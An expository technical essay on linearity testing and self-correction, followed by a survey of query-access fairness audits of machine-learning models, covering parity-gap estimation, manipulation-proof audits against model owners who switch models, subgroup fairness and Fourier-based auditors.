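Suppose P differs from some linear function g on 1 percent of inputs. Each round of the linearity test reads three values, so the equation it checks fails with probability at most 3 percent. If P were at distance 10 percent or more from every linear function, the equation would fail with probability at least 10 percent. A tester can therefore run 400 rounds and reject if the equation fails in more than 24 of them, which gives the right answer in either case with probability above 99 percent. A tester that rejected after a single failure would probably reject P, even though P is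 close enough to g to be corrected.

The correction works because r and x + r are each uniformly random, whatever x is. P is wrong at r with probability 1 percent and wrong at x + r with probability 1 percent. With probability at least 98 percent, both values are right, and then

P(x + r) − P(r) = g(x + r) − g(r) = g(x).

Each corrected answer is therefore wrong with probability at most 2 percent, even at inputs where P itself is always wrong. A majority vote over three random choices of r reduces this to about 0.12 percent, and a vote over five reduces it to less than 0.01 percent.

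After the first two steps, the user can compute g at any input but, as O'Donnell points out in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), still does not know which of the 2^n linear functions g is. Being able to compute g is enough for some purposes. For example, *An Optimal Tester for k-Linear* (2020) describes a tester for whether f is a sum of at most k variables, which first runs the linearity test on f and then examines g instead of f. To find out whether g is the intended function, however, the user has to know something about that function.

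### What the checker has to know

Two different linear functions of n bits differ on half of all inputs. So if g is linear but is not the intended linear function f, comparing it with a trusted value of f at one random input detects the error with probability 1/2. Comparing them at seven random inputs detects it with probability about 99 percent, however large n is. The inputs must be random, because someone who knew them in advance could write a wrong linear function that is right on all seven.

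One could skip the first two steps and compare P with f directly on trusted values, but a 99 percent chance of detecting a program that is wrong on one input in 1,000 would require about 4,600 of them. The linearity test and the correction replace nearly all of these with calls to P.

Alternatively, the checker could have the values of f at the n inputs that contain a single 1, the same inputs a learner would query. But a user who has these values doesn't need P, because they can compute f(x) by adding the values for the positions where x has a 1.

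For some functions of whole numbers, a single known value is enough. Warmbrand's example is f(x) = x mod R, the remainder of x on division by R. This function is linear because the remainder of a sum is the sum of the remainders, reduced modulo R. With R = 7, a wrong program that computes 3x mod 7 is also linear, so it passes the linearity test. A second test picks a random z and checks whether the program P satisfies P(z + 1) = P(z) + 1 modulo R. The wrong program always fails because its value goes up by 3 instead of 1. This test compares the corrected value at 1, P(z + 1) − P(z), with the known value f(1) = 1. That one value determines the linear function because every positive whole number is a sum of ones.

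In the test for multiplication, the equation itself contains the necessary knowledge. For n-bit numbers x1, x2 and y, let x be x1 + x2 if this sum is below 2^n, and x1 + x2 − 2^n otherwise. Let c be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The checker tests whether

P(x1, y) + P(x2, y) = P(x, y) + c·y·2^n.

A program that returns 3xy fails whenever c = 1 and y is not 0, because the two sides of the test then differ by 2y·2^n. This happens about half the time. The checker has to compute y·2^n itself, but in binary that only means writing n zeros after y.

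Warmbrand gives a tester for multiplication modulo R that accepts a program P if it is wrong on at most one input in 864 and rejects it if it is wrong on at least one in 16. For an error probability of 1 percent, the tester makes about 21,000 calls to P. The corrector splits each factor into two random parts, uses P to compute the four products of these parts, and adds them up. If P is wrong on at most one input in 16, all four products are right with probability at least 3/4. The corrector repeats this about 55 times and returns the most common answer.

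The tester has to reject even when the equation fails only rarely, because the function may still be far from linear. MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* gives Coppersmith's example of a function whose value is 0, 1 or −1 when x leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 on division by 3. The equation fails for only 2/9 of all pairs, but the nearest linear function differs from it on 2/3 of inputs. The tester for multiplication modulo R rejects when the equation fails in more than one round in 144.

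Self-correction requires that one can compute f at any input from its values at random inputs. According to *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, Richard Lipton found a corrector that works for every low-degree polynomial. No such corrector exists for monotone functions. Let n be odd, and let f be 1 on inputs with more ones than zeros and 0 elsewhere. Changing f from 0 to 1 at a single input with (n − 1)/2 ones gives another monotone function. Even correct values at all other inputs therefore don't determine the value at this one, and a random sample would almost never include it.

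### When any member of the class will do

A defender of the argument can reply that people often want any object of a certain kind rather than one particular object. For example, a timetable must not put two lessons in the same room at once, and a delivery charge must not fall when the weight of the parcel rises. An object is correct under such a specification if it belongs to the class, so the only remaining problem is the tester's slack, which lets it accept some objects that are close to the class but outside it.

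Goldreich and colleagues describe a design problem in which a graph represents the design, good designs are bipartite, and each edge change costs money. Their bipartiteness tester always accepts a good design and probably rejects one that would be expensive to repair. It may accept a bad design that is cheap to repair. *Property Testing AI* (Lintilhac, 2025) proposes property testing as both a method and a theoretical framework for evaluating AI systems.

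Even when the answer must be exact, a tester can save work by rejecting objects without the property before an exact check. Ron recommends this when most objects without the property are far from having it, especially if the tester has one-sided error. Suppose an exact check takes 1,000 times as long as the tester, 90 percent of objects are far from having the property, and the tester rejects 99 percent of these. About 11 percent of the objects then need the exact check, so the average time per object falls from 1,000 times the tester's running time to about 110 times.

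A rejection can also be useful when only one function is correct. If P should compute a linear function but the equation fails for some x and y, then P is wrong on at least one of the inputs x, y and x + y. The user can conclude this without knowing any correct values, but needs the known values described above to accept P as correct. The linearity test is also used to reject in *probabilistically checkable proofs*, which a verifier can check by reading only a few random positions. According to *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), the verifier can use the test to discard alleged proofs that are not close to the table of a linear function. Further tests can then treat a remaining proof as if it were such a table.

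These examples support a narrower conclusion than the original argument, that rejecting a function far from a class can take much less data than copying a member of the class. For distributions, rejecting can also take less data than accepting if an untrusted prover helps. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) proves that if a class of distributions is efficiently learnable, a verifier can efficiently confirm that an unknown distribution is far from it. The verifier runs the learner to get a hypothesis, and the prover then convinces the verifier that the unknown distribution is far from this hypothesis. Confirming that a distribution is close to the class can still take on the order of √k samples, where k is the number of possible outcomes.

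## Audits of machine-learning models with and without learning the model

A regulator who audits a bank's lending model often cannot inspect the model, but can submit applications and see which ones it approves. The regulator usually wants to estimate a number, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups, and random sampling gives a good estimate without any learning. The auditor has to learn something about the model if the result must remain valid after later changes to the model, or if the audit must cover every subgroup of applicants.

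### Estimating one difference

Let h(x) be 1 if the model h approves applicant x and 0 if it does not, and suppose that every applicant belongs to group A or group B. The parity gap of h is

gap(h) = Pr[h(x) = 1 | x in A] − Pr[h(x) = 1 | x in B].

Demographic parity, one of several definitions of fairness, requires this gap to be close to 0. To estimate it, the auditor draws m random applicants from each group, queries h on all of them and subtracts one approval rate from the other. By Hoeffding's inequality, a form of the additive Chernoff bound, the estimate is wrong by more than ε with probability at most 2·e^(−mε²). For ε = 0.05 and an error probability of 5 percent, this requires

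m ≥ ln 40/0.05² ≈ 1,475.6,

so 1,476 applicants from each group are enough, or 2,952 queries in total. The number grows in proportion to 1/ε², but it does not depend on the kind of model or on how many features the model uses.

Learning the model first would usually take many more examples than estimating the gap directly. Yan and Zhang (2022) show in *Active Fairness Auditing* that a hypothesis within distance α of h has a gap within α/p of h's gap, where p is the smaller group's share of all applicants. If this share is 10 percent, the bound guarantees an estimate within 0.05 only when the hypothesis is within 0.005 of h. For a halfspace over 1,000 features, distribution-free learning to this accuracy takes about 200,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

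The same inequality connects the audit with property testing. Changing h on an α fraction of applicants changes its gap by at most α/p, and changing decisions only in the smaller group achieves this bound. The distance from h to the class of all functions with gap 0 is therefore p·|gap(h)|, apart from rounding. Estimating the gap also estimates this distance, which gives a tolerant tester for the class even though the class is far too large to learn.

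An auditor who knows that the model is simple can sometimes use fewer queries than random sampling. For linear models with d features and a Gaussian distribution in each group, Yan and Zhang's auditor searches along each coordinate axis for the point where the decision changes. These points determine the model's boundary, so the auditor in effect learns the model, using d queries up to logarithmic factors. The better of this method and random sampling takes about min(d, 1/ε²) queries, and no auditor can do much better. For ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400, so the search can only help with models with at most a few hundred features.

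Yan and Zhang also prove a lower bound for every class with VC dimension d of at least 1,600. If ε is at most 1/40, there is a distribution on which any auditor must make on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries. Random sampling is therefore optimal up to a constant factor for classes with large VC dimension.

### When the owner can change the model

The estimate describes the model at the time of the audit. If the bank later switches to another model that gives the same answers on the audited applications, the regulator cannot detect the change by repeating the queries. Yan and Zhang therefore define a stronger guarantee, citing the Volkswagen scandal as an example of a company gaming an audit.

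Suppose the auditor knows that h belongs to a class H, and let S be the set of audited inputs. The version space H(h, S) consists of all members of H that agree with h on S. An audit that outputs the estimate μ is ε-manipulation-proof if

|gap(h′) − μ| ≤ ε for every h′ in H(h, S).

Random sampling does not guarantee that an audit is manipulation-proof. Suppose group A has 800 members, H contains every possible labelling of them, and every model in H rejects all of group B. The auditor queries 400 random members of A and finds that the model approves 200, so it estimates the gap between the groups' approval rates as 0.5. The bank can then approve any number of the other 400, so the actual gap could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. For a manipulation-proof audit with ε = 0.05, the auditor must query at least 720 of the 800.

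The auditor has to shrink the version space until all its members have nearly the same gap. A learner shrinks it until all its members are nearly the same function, which is enough for the audit but can be more than it needs. For example, among parity functions over 1,000 uniformly random bits, where x1 is the applicant's group, the function that copies x1 has gap 1 and every other parity function has gap 0.

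- If h is not the function that copies x1, a random query gives h(x) ≠ x1 with probability 1/2. One such answer proves that the gap is 0, even if 2^999 parity functions still fit.
- If h copies x1, the auditor must rule out every other parity function, which takes 1,000 queries, as many as learning h.

When h copies x1, any change the bank could make would remove the gap, so a regulator who worries only about changes for the worse could stop much earlier. But the definition forbids changes in either direction.

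Yan and Zhang describe the best deterministic audit as a game in which an adversary chooses the answers. Let V be the current version space, and let V[x, y] be the part of it that gives the answer y on input x. If the gaps in V differ by at most 2ε, the remaining cost is 0. Otherwise it is

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of (max over y of Cost(V[x, y])).

The auditor always picks the input whose worse answer leaves the fewest queries still to make. For a finite class, the total number of queries is at most O(ln|H|/ε²), and Yan and Zhang prove that it also stays within the bound for a standard active learner. But under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can approximate this number to within a factor of 0.3·ln|H|.

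They therefore give a more practical algorithm, which starts from a guess g in H. Among the models that agree with g on a set T of inputs, it looks for those with the largest and smallest gaps. If these gaps are too far apart, it adds inputs to T on which one of the two models differs from g. Once the gaps are close, the auditor queries h on T. If h agrees with g there, the audit is complete; otherwise the algorithm uses the new answers to improve the guess. The number of queries exceeds the optimum only by factors logarithmic in the numbers of models and inputs, but the algorithm must solve many optimisation problems over H.

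### Models that can fit any data

Knowing H helps only if H excludes enough functions. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study the case in which H contains every function on a finite population. If the auditor has queried a share s_A of group A and a share s_B of group B, the difference between the largest and smallest gap in the version space is exactly

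2 − (s_A + s_B).

The owner makes the gap largest by approving every unqueried member of A and rejecting every unqueried member of B, and smallest by doing the opposite. The formula does not contain the model's answers, so it does not matter which members of each group the auditor picks. A random sample with the same number of people from each group gives the same guarantee, so no strategy can do better than random sampling.

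However, random sampling gives a poor guarantee here. With 10,000 people in each group, the 1,476 queries per group from the calculation above leave a range of about 1.70, out of a possible 2. To reduce the range to 0.1, the auditor would have to query 95 percent of each group. How the queries are divided between the groups also matters. In a population of 1,000 with 300 people in the smaller group, 300 queries divided in proportion to group size leave a range of 1.4, while querying the whole smaller group leaves 1.0. An auditor who does not know H has to allow for every function, so the same formula applies.

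Models with limited capacity leave less room for manipulation. For lookup tables that store labels for 100 people and reject everyone else, the range in the same population of 1,000 is only 100/300 + 100/700, or about 0.48, before the auditor makes any query. But a class can be hard to audit without containing every function. Godinot and colleagues also consider classes that can fit any labels on the audited people and still predict group membership well for everyone else. They derive a lower bound on the range that depends only on how many people the auditor queries from each group.

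Experiments in 2024 covered linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees, trained on three datasets, the largest with 22,268 rows. Each audit used a tenth of the dataset. On two of the datasets, the audit left a range close to 2 for the most flexible classes. The settings that generalised best were mostly easy to audit, but in most cases an owner could switch to the setting that was hardest to audit while losing less than 1 percent in accuracy. These models are much smaller than current AI systems, so the experiments are only weak evidence about those systems. The formula, however, holds for any class that can fit all labels.

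Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than query access. One option is to stop the owner from switching models. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the owner commits cryptographically to a model and later proves that the fairness gap on the queries the model has answered is below a threshold. Other papers still study audits with query access alone, including *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) and *Fairness Auditing* (2026), which limits the auditor to a fixed budget of queries.

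### Checking every subgroup

A model can treat groups equally and still discriminate against people who belong to a particular combination of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that approves exactly the Black men and the white women. If all four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the model approves half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women.

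Let g(x) be 1 if x belongs to a subgroup and 0 otherwise, and let D(x) be the model's decision. Kearns and colleagues measure the unfairness to the subgroup by

u(g) = Pr[g(x) = 1] · |Pr[D(x) = 1 | g(x) = 1] − Pr[D(x) = 1]|.

For Black women in the example, u(g) is 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8. The first factor gives small subgroups less weight, because an auditor could not measure their approval rates reliably. If a given class of subgroups contains one for which u(g) is large, the auditor must find a subgroup with substantial unfairness.

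Estimating u(g) for every subgroup does not take much data. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, conjunctions define 3^20 subgroups, or about 3.5 billion. If the model approves half of all applicants, u(g) is the absolute value of the average of g(x)·(D(x) − 1/2). By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, 5,133 random examples are enough to estimate u(g) to within 0.05 for every subgroup at once, with an error probability of 5 percent. A single subgroup would need 738. With 100 attributes, about 22,700 examples are enough for all subgroups, but the auditor can no longer go through all 3^100 of them to find the worst one.

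Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a subgroup is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning. A weak agnostic learner receives examples with arbitrary labels. If some member of the class predicts the labels noticeably better than chance, the learner must find a member that also does, possibly by a smaller margin.

The equivalence is easiest to see when the model approves half of all applicants. A short calculation then gives

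Pr[D(x) = g(x)] = 1/2 + 2·E[g(x)·(D(x) − 1/2)],

where E is the average over applicants. If u(g) = γ, either g or its negation therefore predicts the model's decisions with accuracy 1/2 + 2γ. In the example, the rule "approve everyone except Black women" predicts the decision correctly for three quarters of applicants. Assuming that the negation of every subgroup is also in the class, the reduction works in both directions:

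- To audit with a learner, use the model's decisions as labels. If the learner finds a function that predicts them better than chance, this function describes a subgroup that the model treats differently.
- To learn with an auditor, treat the given labels as the decisions of some model. If the auditor finds a subgroup with unfair treatment, membership in this subgroup or its negation predicts the labels better than chance.

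Kearns and colleagues use slightly weaker inequalities, which lose a constant factor. Known hardness results for agnostic learning then also apply to auditing. Under standard assumptions, there are distributions for which no polynomial-time algorithm can audit all subgroups defined by conjunctions, or all those defined by halfspaces.

The auditor only has to learn a rule that predicts the bank's decisions somewhat better than chance from the protected attributes, such as race and gender. It does not have to learn the bank's model, which may use hundreds of features that the auditor never sees. The difficulty of the audit therefore depends on the class of subgroups and the distribution, and a complicated model can be easy to audit if the subgroups are simple enough.

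Kothari and Livni's result on refutation suggests that auditing would not be much easier if the auditor only had to answer "fair" or "unfair", without naming a subgroup. The auditor must answer "fair" if the model decides by coin toss, since it then treats all subgroups alike, and "unfair" if membership in some subgroup predicts the decisions. An auditor that can tell these cases apart can serve as a refuter, which Kothari and Livni's method converts into an agnostic learner, though its hypotheses need not be subgroups in the class.

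*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the problem as hard in the worst case but tractable with standard heuristics. Kearns and colleagues, for example, used linear regression to search for subgroups defined by halfspaces over 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. If the search finds a subgroup, the auditor can confirm the unfairness on fresh data. If it finds none, it may have missed one, so a heuristic cannot prove that a model is fair.

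### Auditing through Fourier coefficients

In *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024) propose a method for estimating several properties of a model without reconstructing it. The method uses the model's Fourier coefficients, which under the uniform distribution are the correlations c_S from the proof of the linearity test.

The auditor searches for the large coefficients with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm:

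1. Put all sets S in one bucket.
2. Split each bucket in two, according to whether S contains the next feature.
3. Use queries to estimate the sum of c_S² in each new bucket, and discard the bucket if the sum is too small.
4. Repeat until every remaining bucket contains a single set.

To find all coefficients of size at least 0.1, the auditor can discard buckets whose sum is below 0.01. If the estimates are exact, at most 100 buckets remain after each round, because the squares of all the c_S add up to 1. With 50 features, the auditor examines at most 10,000 buckets instead of 2^50 coefficients.

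One of the properties is robustness, the probability that the model's output changes when each feature flips independently with probability q. Under the uniform distribution, this equals

1/2 − 1/2·Σ (1 − 2q)^|S|·c_S²,

where |S| is the number of features in S. (Ajarra and colleagues equate the probability with the sum alone, which must be a slip.) The auditor adds up the terms for the large coefficients and ignores the rest.

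The auditor doesn't need the search to estimate the parity gap under the uniform distribution. The gap equals the coefficient of the set that contains only the group feature, an average that the auditor can estimate from 2,952 random queries, as before. Ajarra and colleagues' bound for the gap is also of order 1/ε². Their quadratic equation for the gap under other distributions is wrong as printed. For a model that copies x1 and ignores the group, it gives a gap of √2 under the uniform distribution, while the true gap is 0.

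The claimed number of queries for estimating robustness is about 1/ε, times a factor that depends on the coefficients, compared with 1/ε² for random sampling. The dependence on 1/ε cannot hold for every model. Suppose a separate toss of a coin with an unknown bias near 1/4 determined the model's output on each input. Each new query would then reveal only one more toss. Estimating the robustness to within ε would require estimating the bias to within about ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

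The 2024 experiments favour the Fourier method. For logistic regression on the COMPAS reoffending dataset, its average error in estimating the gap was 0.006, against 0.077 for random sampling. With 1,000 samples from the same dataset, its error in estimating the robustness was 0.078 in one setting, against 0.333 for random sampling. The robustness comparison is weak evidence for the method, however, because an average of 1,000 independent yes-or-no outcomes has a standard error of at most 0.016, so sampling noise cannot explain an error of 0.333.

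The search probably does not avoid learning either. A parity function has only one nonzero coefficient, and finding it identifies the function. By the bit-counting argument, this takes about 1,000 queries for 1,000 features, whereas the number of queries that random sampling needs to estimate the function's gap or robustness does not depend on the number of features. For any model with only a few large coefficients, a list of those coefficients and their values already approximates the model well.

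Ajarra and colleagues call their auditor manipulation-proof in a different sense from Yan and Zhang. Their definition requires a large set of models that all have nearly the same gap. It does not prevent an owner from switching to a model outside this set that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Since Ajarra and colleagues assume nothing about the class, the formula of Godinot and colleagues still applies.

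### Learning comparisons instead of the model

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, take an approach between learning the model and auditing without learning it. Their auditor learns "bias probes", functions that compare the model's treatment of people from different groups. The probes show where in the input space the differences are large and give an estimate of the overall gap.

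The number of queries depends on a dimension of the class of comparisons that plays a role similar to the VC dimension, and on the class's "inter-group star number", which measures how well the class can single out individual combinations of people from different groups. Ajarra and Basu present this result as an answer to an open question from Yan and Zhang, who had suggested basing audits on disagreement about the gap.

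The lower bound grows in proportion to the dimension. It can only apply to learning the comparisons, because random sampling estimates the gap itself without depending on the dimension. An auditor who wants only the gap therefore doesn't need the probes, but finding out where the gap arises requires learning more about the model.

A variant of the algorithm tolerates an owner who falsifies each comparison with probability below 1/2. Ajarra and Basu also aim to keep the model confidential. They prove that selecting a limited set of comparisons that distinguishes all candidate models is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, so an auditor might still be able to reconstruct a particular owner's model.
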